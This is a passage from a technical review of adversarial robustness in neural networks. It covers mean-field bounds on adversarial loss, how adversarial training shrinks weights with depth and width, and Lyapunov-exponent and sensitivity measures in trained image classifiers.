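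In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (2019), Luca Cardelli and colleagues derived an upper bound on the probability that a function drawn from such a posterior changes by more than a given amount anywhere near a test input. They used the Borell–TIS inequality and Dudley's theorem, as De Palma and colleagues later did for untrained networks. The bound can be used to check a particular model at a particular input, but it does not imply that posteriors are robust in general.

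Ginevra Carbone and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, with unlimited data, an attack based on the gradient averaged over the posterior has no direction to follow. Natural images lie roughly on a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. Training on unlimited data determines the function on that surface but not how it changes in directions that leave the surface, which attackers exploit. Each network in the posterior can have a steep gradient in those directions, but the gradients differ from network to network and cancel in the average. Experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, supported the claim.

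The argument depends on a limit of infinite width and infinite data, and practical Bayesian networks do not seem to share the property. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner, Tsilivis and Kempe (2024) found that fairly simple attacks defeated Bayesian networks trained with leading approximate methods and even with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful sampling method in common use. The attacks also defeated schemes that use the network's uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs. Feng and colleagues attributed several earlier claims of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. These results weaken the suggestion by De Palma and colleagues that their trained networks were fragile because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference.

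### When networks learn features

If fragility came mainly from staying near the initial weights, networks that learn features should be more robust. Tsilivis and Kempe followed the tangent kernel of a convolutional network with six convolutional layers as it trained on CIFAR-10, well outside the kernel regime. Under both ordinary and adversarial training the kernel changed rapidly at first. Adversarial training moved it farther but then left it nearly constant after a few passes through the data, with a size orders of magnitude smaller than under ordinary training. A larger share of it was also concentrated in the top 20 eigenvalues, which in the fixed-kernel experiments belonged to the most robust features. When they froze the kernel after 25 or 50 passes and continued adversarial training on the linearized network, progress stagnated, and the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was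 larger the earlier they froze it. So robust training seems to depend on changing the kernel. (Mean-field analyses of adversarial training study the same process from the random-weight side.)

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared lazy and feature-learning networks on a small logical task, XOR, with continuous inputs. The feature-learning networks ignored irrelevant inputs and generalized to a region left out of training, which the lazy networks did not. The feature-learning networks were also more robust to noise in their internal states, but noise along the surface of valid inputs affected both kinds about equally. The perturbations were random, so the results do not show how robust either kind is to adversarial attacks.

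Experiments on other kernels suggest the opposite. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers based on Gaussian and Laplacian kernels with fully connected and convolutional networks. Neither kernel is a tangent kernel, though earlier work showed that on a sphere the Laplacian kernel can represent the same functions as the tangent kernel of a deep ReLU network. On three datasets of small grayscale images, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained networks as the attack grew stronger, and in some cases the gap in accuracy reached 40 percentage points.

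On images of handwritten Japanese characters with pixel changes of up to 40/255, a Gaussian kernel with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The same type of kernel with squared loss, which corresponds more closely to the tangent-kernel formula, kept only 12.5%. The loss function and the tuning evidently matter at least as much as the choice between a kernel and a network. The logistic classifiers also tended to be less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, they lost their advantage over a small convolutional network, which did better against attacks that limit the change per pixel.

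Yadav and colleagues also tested feature learning directly, using recursive feature machines. These start from a fixed kernel and repeatedly rescale the input space according to the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{T}$ over the training set, which makes the kernel more sensitive in directions where the predictor already varies most. A few rounds often improved ordinary accuracy, but further rounds reduced robustness. On photographs of house numbers, the rescaling raised the base kernel's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the resulting classifier outperformed all the other models, including under attack. So whether learned features help or hurt depends on which directions training amplifies, and how far the weights have moved does not determine those directions.

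## What the theory says about adversarial training

The growth factor χ describes perturbations that do not depend on the network's weights, but adversarial training tailors each perturbation to the current weights. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (2023), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki addressed this mismatch for networks with ReLU-like activations by bounding how far an attack can move the output of a random network. They then used the bound to predict how adversarial training changes the weights. Their experiments support the prediction that robust training needs wide networks, although several steps of the derivation hold only at the very start of training.

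### Perturbations that depend on the weights

Consider a single unit with $N$ random weights $w_j$ of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. A perturbation $v$ of its inputs changes its pre-activation by $w\cdot v$, and the square of this change is

$$(w\cdot v)^2 = \sum_{j,k} w_j w_k\, v_j v_k .$$

If $v$ does not depend on the weights, the terms with $j \ne k$ average to zero, leaving $\sigma_w^2|v|^2/N$. The calculation of χ relies on this cancellation in every layer. If an attacker chooses $v$ based on $w$, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' example of a linear unit, the terms no longer cancel. In a deep network, the best perturbation depends on the weights of all layers, so averaging over one layer at a time cannot describe it.

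Kumano and colleagues therefore treat the network as a whole. In their set-up, a fixed random matrix $P_{\text{in}}$ turns the $n$ inputs into $N$ numbers, $L$ trainable layers of width $N$ follow, and a fixed random matrix $P_{\text{out}}$ produces $k$ outputs. Since each ReLU unit is either active or inactive at a given input, the network there is a product of matrices plus a constant:

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + a(x), \qquad J(x) = P_{\text{out}} D_L W^L \cdots D_1 W^1 P_{\text{in}} .$$

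In this exact formula, each $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. $J(x)$ is the input Jacobian, and $a(x)$ collects the effects of the biases.

In a very wide network, the entries of $J(x)$ at any fixed input are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance $\chi^L/n$. The entries of $a(x)$ are also Gaussian, with variance $(\sigma_b^2/2)(1 + \chi + \dots + \chi^{L-1})$, and are independent of $J(x)$. Here χ is $\sigma_w^2/2$ for a plain ReLU network and $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$ for the paper's residual network. (The paper writes it as ω.)

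These distributions do not depend on $x$, even though $x$ determines which units are active. Every pre-activation is symmetric around zero, so each unit is active with probability one half whatever the input. Within a single network, $J$ still differs from input to input. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 10 layers, the correlation between the same entry of $J$ at two unrelated inputs was only 0.03.

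As long as the perturbation does not switch units on or off, the attack now depends on the weights only through one Gaussian matrix, so finding the worst perturbation becomes a standard matrix problem.

### The bound on the adversarial loss

Kumano and colleagues define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the output that a perturbation $r$ of size at most ε can cause, and bound it by

$$\max_{\|r\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+r) - f(x)\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\beta\,\chi^{L/2} .$$

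The factor β depends on which norms measure the perturbation and the change in the output. These are its values for the most useful pairs, with an example for MNIST's 784 pixels and ten classes:

| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the output change | β | $n = 784$, $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ | 22.3 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | $1 + \sqrt{k/n}$ | 1.11 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.11 |

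Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move every input entry by ε in the direction that raises a chosen output. The effects add up to ε times the sum of $n$ absolute values, each about $\sqrt{2\chi^L/(\pi n)}$ on average. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best input perturbation for changing one output lies along the corresponding row of $J$, which has length $\chi^{L/2}$. If all outputs count together, β comes from the largest singular value of a $k \times n$ Gaussian matrix. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker's best choice is to change a single entry, and the effect is the length of one column of $J$.

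Most of the variation in β arises because the norms assign different sizes to the same perturbation. If the permitted perturbation size scales with $n$ as the norm of the input does, an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack changes a single output by an amount of order $\sqrt n$.

The bound depends on the depth $L$ only through the factor $\chi^{L/2}$. It shrinks exponentially with depth when $\chi < 1$ and grows exponentially when $\chi > 1$, at the same rate as the length of a small random perturbation.

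This dependence on the phase does not contradict the earlier result that the phase cancels in the boundary distance of ReLU networks without biases. The adversarial loss measures how far the output moves, whether or not the label changes, and the output itself also scales as $\chi^{L/2}$. The same framework shows the cancellation directly. For a single-output network without biases and an input of length $\sqrt n$, it gives the probability that one gradient-sign step of size ε changes the sign of the output as

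$$\operatorname{erf}\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{n/\pi}\big),$$

where erf is the error function. For 784 inputs and ε = 0.1 this is 97%, whatever the weight variance.

The proof of the bound has a gap. Because the perturbed input $x + r$ depends on the weights, the bound has to cover the largest Jacobian along the path from $x$ to $x + r$, but the Gaussian result holds only for inputs chosen independently of the weights. If ε is so small that no unit switches, the Jacobian is constant along the path and the gap disappears. For larger ℓ2 perturbations of wide networks without biases, the error is probably modest, since Dirksen and colleagues showed that the steepest slope anywhere is only of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ at χ = 1. Under an ℓ1 limit, the error could be much larger, because the same work found inputs where a single entry dominates the gradient.

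Kumano and colleagues tested the bound on untrained networks with three layers of 40,000 units, using an iterative gradient attack to search for the worst perturbation. The resulting losses were close to the bound for every norm pair tested, though a few samples slightly exceeded it. When both norms were ℓ2, the prediction was accurate only at widths above about 10,000 units, but for the other pairs 100 units were enough. In deeper networks, the ℓ2 losses rose above the bound, probably because of the finite width. The ℓ∞ losses fell below it, which Kumano and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the worst perturbation.

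### How adversarial training shrinks the weights

Adversarial training, as the paper models it, minimizes the sum of the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss. To make this tractable, Kumano and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with its upper bound. In a plain ReLU network, the weight variance is the sum of all squared weights divided by $LN$, so

$$\chi = \frac{1}{2LN}\sum_W W^2 .$$

The bound therefore acts as a penalty on the total squared weight. Its derivative with respect to any single weight is

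$$\frac{\partial}{\partial W}\big(\varepsilon\beta\chi^{L/2}\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{2N}\,\chi^{L/2-1}\,W .$$

Gradient descent thus shrinks every weight by the same relative amount. Since $d(W^2)/dt = 2W\,dW/dt$, the weight variance falls at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_w^2}{dt} = -\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{N}\,\chi^{L/2-1}\,\sigma_w^2 ,$$

and for a network that starts at χ = 1,

$$\sigma_w^2(t) \approx \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{N}\,t\Big)\,\sigma_w^2(0) .$$

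The published formula has half this rate because its derivation omits the factor of 2 in $d(W^2)/dt$. The choice of norms affects only β, so the variance falls in the same way under every kind of attack, but at different speeds. The variance falls more slowly in wider networks.

The time $t$ is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The paper's main test trained 10-layer networks on MNIST for 2,000 steps with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.0001, $t$ is only 0.2 at the end of training. For a width of 1,000, the published formula predicts that the weight variance falls from 2 to 1.9987, and the corrected one predicts a fall to 1.9973. The measured curves followed the published formula, so the variance fell about half as fast as the paper's assumptions imply. One possible reason is that the attacks did not reach the upper bound that the paper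 uses in place of the adversarial loss.

The derivation also assumes that the ordinary loss leaves the weight variance unchanged. This is plausible early in training, when the outputs are still unrelated to the labels. Later, the ordinary loss can make the weights larger, because larger weights produce larger outputs, which lowers the loss on inputs the network already classifies correctly.

Ordinary weight regularization, which penalizes the squared weights, also reduces the variance. For a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units and 224 × 224-pixel color photographs as input, Kumano and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with ε = 0.1 shrinks the weights about a thousand times faster than this penalty does. That ratio depends on the very weak penalty they chose for the comparison.

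### Three predictions about depth and width

Deep, narrow plain networks should become untrainable during adversarial training. As a gradient passes backward from the output to the input of a network with $L$ layers, its squared length changes by a factor of $\chi^L$. Kumano and colleagues treat a network as untrainable once this factor falls below 0.0001. A 20-layer network reaches that point when χ has dropped from 1 to 0.63, which corresponds to a 37% loss of weight variance. Careful initialization does not prevent this, because the adversarial loss keeps shrinking the weights afterward.

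The paper calculates when this happens by extending the straight-line formula for $\sigma_w^2(t)$, which is accurate only for much smaller changes. Solving the differential equation exactly gives

$$\chi(t) = \Big[1 + \Big(\frac L2 - 1\Big)\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{N}\,t\Big]^{-1/(L/2-1)} .$$

The decline slows because the adversarial loss shrinks along with the weights. In a 20-layer network with χ = 0.63, the relative rate of decline falls to 1/63 of its initial value, and reaching this point takes about 19 times as long as the straight line implies. In both versions, a deep network's width must grow in proportion to its depth for the network to remain trainable for a given time.

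Residual networks should remain trainable. Their χ is $1 + \sigma_w^2/2$, which cannot fall below 1 even as the weights shrink, because the skip connections still carry the gradient. Smaller weights only bring χ closer to 1. If the initial weights are so large that gradients explode, adversarial training should eventually shrink them enough for the network to train.

Capacity should also fall during adversarial training, and fastest in deep networks. Kumano and colleagues measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies each weight by the derivative of an output with respect to it, adds up these products, squares the sum and then adds up the squares for all outputs. For a plain network without biases that starts at χ = 1, they obtain an average of

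$$Lk\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon\beta L}{2N}\,t\Big) .$$

Ignoring constants, this is $L - tL^2/N$. Initial capacity grows as $L$, but the loss of capacity grows as $L^2$, so doubling the depth requires four times the width to keep the two in balance. In 500-step adversarial training runs on MNIST, deeper networks did start with a higher norm and lose it faster, while wider ones kept more of it.

The Fisher–Rao norm is a questionable measure of capacity here. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, so the norm is exactly $L^2\|f(x)\|_2^2$. The paper's average is smaller by a factor of $L$ because it treats the contributions of different weights as uncorrelated. The predicted loss of capacity is therefore a reduction in output size, which can make training harder but does not by itself change any decision.

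### Tests on trained networks

Kumano and colleagues adversarially trained plain ReLU networks of many widths and depths on MNIST, using ℓ∞ perturbations. As predicted, the deep and narrow networks could not fit the training set. With 20 layers, a width of 256 was too narrow, but 512 was enough. Ordinary training reached high accuracy at every width and depth, and so did adversarial training of residual networks, so the difficulty was specific to adversarial training of plain networks.

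The paper sets the position of the boundary between success and failure by assuming that a network must stay trainable until $t = 160$, a value chosen to fit the results rather than predicted by the theory. For 20 layers, this puts the critical width at about 480 if ε is 0.1 and about 1,450 if ε is 0.3. The main text gives 0.3 for this experiment and the appendix gives 0.1, but only 0.1 fits the plotted boundary.

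The experiment also involves much larger changes in the weights than the test of the variance formula, in which the weight variance fell by less than 0.1%. The explanation for the failure at 20 layers requires a fall of 37%. The results therefore support the predicted pattern but do not show directly that shrinking weights cause the failure.

Kumano and colleagues trained residual networks adversarially for 200 passes through MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to see whether width still matters at the end of training. They then measured accuracy on test images under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by at most 0.1.

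| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 34.0% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 87.9% | 67.9% | 66.8% |

Width had a large effect on accuracy under attack, while depth had very little. On MNIST, a network with 5 layers of 250 units reached 45.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 8.7% for a network with 20 layers of 125 units and the same number of trainable weights. For a fixed number of parameters, a small fully connected network should therefore be made wider rather than deeper.

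These results do not fit the more specific prediction that capacity depends on $L^2/N$. Networks with 5 layers of 250 units and 10 layers of 1,000 units have the same value of $L^2/N$, but their accuracies on MNIST were 45.8% and 88.4%. At a width of 1,000, going from 5 to 20 layers multiplied $L^2/N$ by 16 but lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The theory classifies the narrowest residual networks as trainable, but they did no better than guessing, so gradients that neither vanish nor explode are evidently not enough for robustness.

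Larger networks may behave differently. In experiments with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that widening a network does not necessarily improve robustness under adversarial training, because wider networks are less stable under perturbation. Discussing this result, Kumano and colleagues suggest that width increases both capacity and instability, and that the dataset and architecture determine which effect is stronger. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but it also means that the mean-field theory alone cannot predict whether a wider network will be more robust.

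The bound on the adversarial loss also became less accurate during ordinary training. In three-layer networks of width 10,000 trained on MNIST, a growing gap between the bound and the measured loss appeared within 1,000 steps for three of the norm pairs. Kumano and colleagues did not report the same measurement for adversarial training, and they describe finding a tight bound for fully trained networks as an open problem.

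### Convergence in the kernel regime

The convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues seems to imply the opposite about deep plain networks, since it guarantees that adversarial training succeeds if they are wide enough. In the theorem, each layer's weight matrix may move at most $R/\sqrt N$ from its initial value, and training projects it back if it goes farther. Training takes about $R^2L^2/\delta^2$ steps to come within δ of the best robust training loss in this region.

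The attack can be any procedure, even one whose perturbations jump when the weights change slightly. The usual convergence proofs don't apply because they need a smooth loss. Gao and colleagues instead use online learning theory, treating the attack at each step as a new, adversarially chosen loss function. The argument works because the network's output is nearly linear in the weights close to initialization.

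The two results are compatible because they concern very different widths. Gao and colleagues' result requires a width of at least order $R^9L^{16}/\delta^7$, which is $10^{23}$ for $R = 1$, ten layers and δ = 0.1. At such widths, each weight matrix may move by only a tiny fraction of its initial length of about $\sqrt{2N}$, so the weight variance cannot fall far enough to make the gradients vanish. Kumano and colleagues' formulas also predict that the problem disappears as the width grows. The two results differ in how much width an extra layer requires, and the widths of the practical networks in the MNIST experiments are far closer to the mean-field estimate than to one that grows as the sixteenth power of the depth.

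The guarantee also covers only the attack used in training, so a stronger one may still succeed. Gao and colleagues' argument for a near-zero robust loss can require exponential width. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removed this requirement for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It proves that a network with a small worst-case training loss exists near the random initial weights, and that standard adversarial training finds one. The required width and number of steps grow only polynomially with the input dimension, the number of examples and the inverse of the desired loss.

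Both convergence theorems cover only training inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues found that lazily trained networks are fragile on new inputs. The gap in robustness between training and test inputs is also large in practical networks, which, unlike lazily trained ones, learn features. Kumano and colleagues cite a residual network that, after adversarial training, had 96% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images.

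## Measured sensitivity in trained classifiers

After training, a network's weights no longer follow the distribution that mean-field theory uses to compute χ, but researchers can still measure how strongly the network stretches small perturbations. Several groups have compared these measurements with classification errors and adversarial attacks. Within one network, inputs where the stretching is strong are often near the decision boundary. Stretching is less reliable for comparing how easily two networks are fooled, because the loss function, the output scale and the layer measured can all change it without moving the boundary.

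### An exponent for every input

Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the last hidden layer with respect to the input, and $s_{\max}$ its largest singular value. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent at $x$ is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\,\ln s_{\max}\big(J(x)\big).$$

To first order, the first $L$ layers multiply the length of a perturbation in the most sensitive direction by $e^{L\lambda(x)}$. The effect on the output also depends on the readout weights.

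The exponent λ describes the most sensitive direction and can vary from input to input, whereas χ is a single number for an average direction. In an infinitely wide random network, λ is the same at every input. For ReLU units with Gaussian weights, the earlier formula for the largest singular value gives $\lambda \approx \tfrac12\ln\chi + \ln(2eL)/(2L)$, which is 0.117 for 20 layers at χ = 1. Any variation between inputs therefore comes from finite width or training.

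### Ridges between classes

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this field for trained tanh networks. In their first task, the networks classified two-dimensional points as inside or outside a closed curve, so the researchers could plot the exponent at every point. The networks trained on 36,000 points with a squared-error loss and reached at least 98% accuracy.

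In narrow, deep networks, the large positive exponents formed ridges along the boundary between the classes. The direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to the ridge, so a small step across the boundary greatly changed the output. The exponents were low away from the ridges.

The total stretching on a ridge, $e^{L\lambda}$, stopped growing once the networks were deep enough, because training requires the output to change by about 1 between neighboring training points of opposite classes, and the distance between those points does not depend on depth. If that distance is 0.01, the network must stretch it by a factor of about 100, which takes an exponent $\lambda$ of 0.46 with 10 layers and 0.115 with 40. Comparing $\lambda$ across networks of different depths can therefore be misleading, and $L\lambda$ is the better quantity.

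Training also removed most of the initial phase's influence on the network's typical sensitivity. Storm and colleagues started networks with 8 layers of 50 units from three weight variances, one on the edge of chaos and one on each side of it. By the end of training, all three distributions of exponents were centered near zero. The initial χ does affect how easily such a network trains.

As the width grew, the ridges faded and the exponent became nearly the same everywhere. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network instead maps the inputs into so many dimensions that a linear readout can separate the classes. Supporting this, they found that networks with two random, untrained hidden layers became more accurate as the width increased, although fully trained networks still did better. The infinite-width theory thus describes the exponents best in the networks where they carry the least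 information about the boundary. Very wide networks in the kernel regime still have many adversarial examples, so the absence of ridges does not make a network safe.

The second task was MNIST, on which a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units reached 98.88% accuracy. Digits with larger exponents were more often misclassified, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about them. The team also tracked the exponent along a series of small adversarial changes that turned a 9 into a 4. It started low, rose near the decision boundary and fell again on the other side, so its value at the original image gave little indication of vulnerability to the attack. Storm and colleagues write that the two ways of learning may differ in their vulnerability to attack, but they did not test this.

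### The susceptibility ratio

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the stretching with actual attacks instead of derivatives. For an input $x$ and an adversarial perturbation $r$, the susceptibility ratio is

$$\psi = \frac{|f(x+r) - f(x)|}{|r|},$$

where $f$ is the vector of all outputs and the bars denote the root-mean-square size of a vector's entries. The attack takes five gradient steps to change the output as much as possible at a fixed perturbation size. A geometric mean over inputs and perturbation sizes then gives one number for the whole network.

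The root-mean-square convention makes the numbers look large. With 101 outputs and a 224 × 224 color photograph as input, a ratio of 781 would correspond to a Euclidean stretch of only about 20.

Kent tested convolutional networks of different depths and widths, first with random weights on random inputs and then after training on Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. These are the ratios for networks with 32 channels:

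| Layers | Random weights, random inputs | Trained, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

In the random networks, the ratio grew roughly exponentially up to 32 layers, as expected above the edge of chaos. The trained networks were far more sensitive, but their sensitivity depended much less on depth. Going from 2 to 32 layers multiplied the ratio by 146 in the random networks and by 5.5 in the trained ones. The inputs differed as well as the weights, so training may not account for the whole difference. The number of channels had no clear effect in either case. In residual networks, the ratio hardly changed with depth, from 781 with 18 layers to 847 with 152.

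Trained models with higher ratios tended to be more vulnerable: the ratio's correlation with accuracy under attack was −0.911 for perturbations of size 0.01. This is the best direct evidence that a stretching measure can rank networks, but the conditions were favorable. All the networks learned the same task with the same loss and training recipe, so their outputs were probably similar in scale, and Kent attacked only images that every model had classified correctly.

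The scale of the outputs generally matters, because rescaling the last layer changes the ratio without changing any decision. Kent therefore estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the output's distance from the nearest tie between two classes by the ratio. This is the same fraction as before, output over gradient. Kent warns that it substantially overestimates the distance within which no attack can succeed, because the ratio is an average, not a maximum.

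Kent also defends measuring output changes for their own sake. Suppose the same attack moves one model's probability for the right class from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's from 0.55 to 0.45. Only the second model changes its answer, but the first has moved three times as far, and its initial confidence may have been due to overfitting. The argument is reasonable for tasks without sharp decisions, such as generating images. For a classifier, how far the output moves is a different question from whether the answer changes.

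### Penalizing large exponents

If large exponents cause fragility, reducing them should help. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried this in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. They used neural ordinary differential equations, where the signal changes continuously according to $dx/dt = F(x, t)$ and $F$ contains the trainable weights. A residual network corresponds to solving such an equation in discrete steps, one per layer. Time takes the place of depth, so the exponent over the interval from 0 to $t$ is $1/t$ times the logarithm of the greatest stretching.

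The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, known as two moons. With ordinary training, two differently built models both developed a ridge of large exponents that closely followed the decision boundary. Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average over the training points of

$$\max\{\lambda(x),\, 0.05\},$$

where the exponent covers only the time from 0 to $T_1$, out of a total of 10.

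Penalizing the whole interval reduced the exponents almost everywhere but left the classification nearly unchanged, because the final linear layer, which the exponents do not include, compensated for the weaker stretching. Penalizing only the early part of the interval had more effect. With $T_1 = 2$ for one model and $T_1 = 6$ for the other, the ridge in the center of the plane disappeared or blurred, and the band of inputs to which the model gave a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 widened. Both models still separated the training data. The shorter interval also saves computation, since the work of computing the penalty's gradient grows with the square of $T_1$.

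Kuehn and Wöhrer describe this as improved adversarial robustness, but they support the claim only with plots of the exponents and predicted probabilities, and do not report accuracy under attack. A wider uncertain band means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary and could make attacks easier to detect. But the boundary may be no farther from the data, because a model can widen the band by making its output less steep, without changing any decision.

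### The same boundary with different sensitivity

Panahi and colleagues proved that the link between ridges and boundaries depends on how a classifier is trained. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different means and the same variance in every direction. The best possible boundary is the flat surface halfway between the means. Let $r$ be the signed distance of an input from that surface, and let α be the distance between the means divided by the variance. The theorems describe ideal classifiers, which minimize their loss exactly on unlimited data.

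| Output | Value | Sensitivity to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class | $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$ | $\frac{\alpha}{4}\operatorname{sech}^2(\alpha r/2)$ |
| Logit, squared-error loss | $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$ | $\frac{\alpha}{2}\operatorname{sech}^2(\alpha r/2)$ |
| Logit, cross-entropy loss | $\alpha r$ | $\alpha$ |

A logit is the output before it is converted into a probability, and cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers. Because sech² is 1 at zero and falls off on both sides, the sensitivity of the first two outputs peaks exactly on the boundary. The cross-entropy logit has no such peak because it is equally sensitive everywhere. Yet all three outputs classify each input the same way, so an input's distance to the boundary is the same for all three.

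Sensitivity alone therefore does not give the distance to the boundary. Dividing the output by its gradient gives a better estimate, but its accuracy depends on the loss. For the cross-entropy logit, the estimate is exactly $|r|$. For the squared-error logit, it is $\sinh(\alpha|r|)/\alpha$, which is accurate close to the boundary but much too large farther away. For an input that belongs to its class with 98% probability ($\alpha|r| = 4$), it overestimates the distance by a factor of 6.8.

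With three classes, sensitivity can have a local minimum at the boundary between two of them. Panahi and colleagues place the three class means at equal distances from one another and measure the sensitivity of the class probabilities. At a point on the boundary between two classes, those two each have probability $a$ and the third has $1-2a$. If $a$ is above $(\sqrt{57}-3)/12 \approx 0.379$, sensitivity has a local maximum at the boundary, as in the two-class case. If $a$ is below this value, the third class is almost as likely as the other two, and sensitivity increases as the input moves off the boundary. This happens because the move makes one of the tied classes less likely, which leaves more of the probability to the other two, and the probabilities change fastest when two classes share nearly all of it. In both cases, the most sensitive direction points straight across the boundary.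 A small trained network showed the predicted minimum at $a = 0.35$ and the predicted maximum at $a = 0.40$.

The exponents of a hidden layer can also misplace the decision boundary, because the readout may not use everything the layer computes. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden units compute $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1 - 1))$, but the readout uses only the first, so the boundary is at $x_1 = 0$. The hidden layer's largest stretching factor is 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, so the hidden exponents form a ridge away from the boundary.

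This qualifies the earlier experiments without contradicting them. Storm and colleagues, like Kuehn and Wöhrer, measured exponents before the final linear layer, and both groups' two-dimensional models used a squared-error loss and had very little room for hidden features that the readout ignores. Ridges are less certain in a wide network with a cross-entropy loss. Panahi and colleagues found many exceptions even in a small network with four units per layer, trained on the two-moons task with cross-entropy, where 19.2% of the test points had a larger hidden stretching than the nearest boundary point.

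They then fine-tuned a copy of the network to concentrate stretching at the boundary and suppress the stretching that the readout ignores. The share of exceptions fell to 0.12%, while accuracy hardly changed. Kuehn and Wöhrer had almost the opposite goal of removing the ridge. Neither paper tested its models against attacks, so there is no evidence yet about which pattern of exponents is safer.

### Sensitivity and generalization

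The average-case quantity closest to χ is the Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every input entry receives independent noise of variance $v$, the expected squared change in the output is $v$ times the squared norm. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured this norm in thousands of fully connected networks that differed in width, depth, activation, initialization and training method. Nearly all of the networks classified their training images perfectly.

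Networks with a smaller norm tended to be more accurate on new images. Changes that usually harm generalization, such as training on random labels, raised the norm, and changes that help, such as adding shifted copies of the images, lowered it. The norm also varied across inputs. Along closed paths through MNIST training images, a trained network was much less sensitive near the images than between them.

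Novak and colleagues used the Jacobian of the class probabilities and found that of the logits less predictive. With two classes and logit $f$, the gradient of the probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla f .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the network is confident, so the norm of $\nabla p$ depends on both the steepness of the logit and its size. This probably makes it a better guide to errors on new images, but it can also make a fragile network look robust. For example, an input with a logit of 2 and a logit gradient of norm 1 has an estimated boundary distance of 2. Multiplying the last layer by ten leaves that distance unchanged but reduces the norm of $\nabla p$ from 0.105 to about 0.00000002.

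Novak and colleagues stress that they studied average sensitivity and ordinary test accuracy, whereas work on adversarial examples concerns very specific perturbations. A network can become less sensitive on average without becoming more robust to adversarial perturbations, and vice versa.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how a network arranges its classes internally. They train one layer at a time, without sending an error signal back through the whole network. Each layer's loss combines the classification error of a random, temporary readout with a term that pushes the ratio of between-class to within-class distances toward a chosen value slightly above 1.

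Ren and colleagues tested tanh networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on small grayscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinarily trained networks, but it fell more slowly under the fast gradient sign method and under random noise. Readouts from deeper layers were more robust than those from earlier ones, so the growth of vulnerability with depth that Kent found is not inevitable. They connect the robustness to the variances of the hidden signals along their principal directions. The small variances decay more slowly with ordinary training, which they interpret as a less smooth representation that can map similar inputs to distant points.

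However, the earlier curvature experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that one-step attacks are a weak test. Layer-by-layer training can evidently change the effect of depth, but a stronger attack might considerably reduce the advantage.

### Why batch normalization should make gradients explode

Batch normalization takes each unit's values over a group of inputs (a batch), subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. It allows a test of mean-field theory at the level of architecture, because the theory makes a definite prediction about its effect and engineers can add or remove it.

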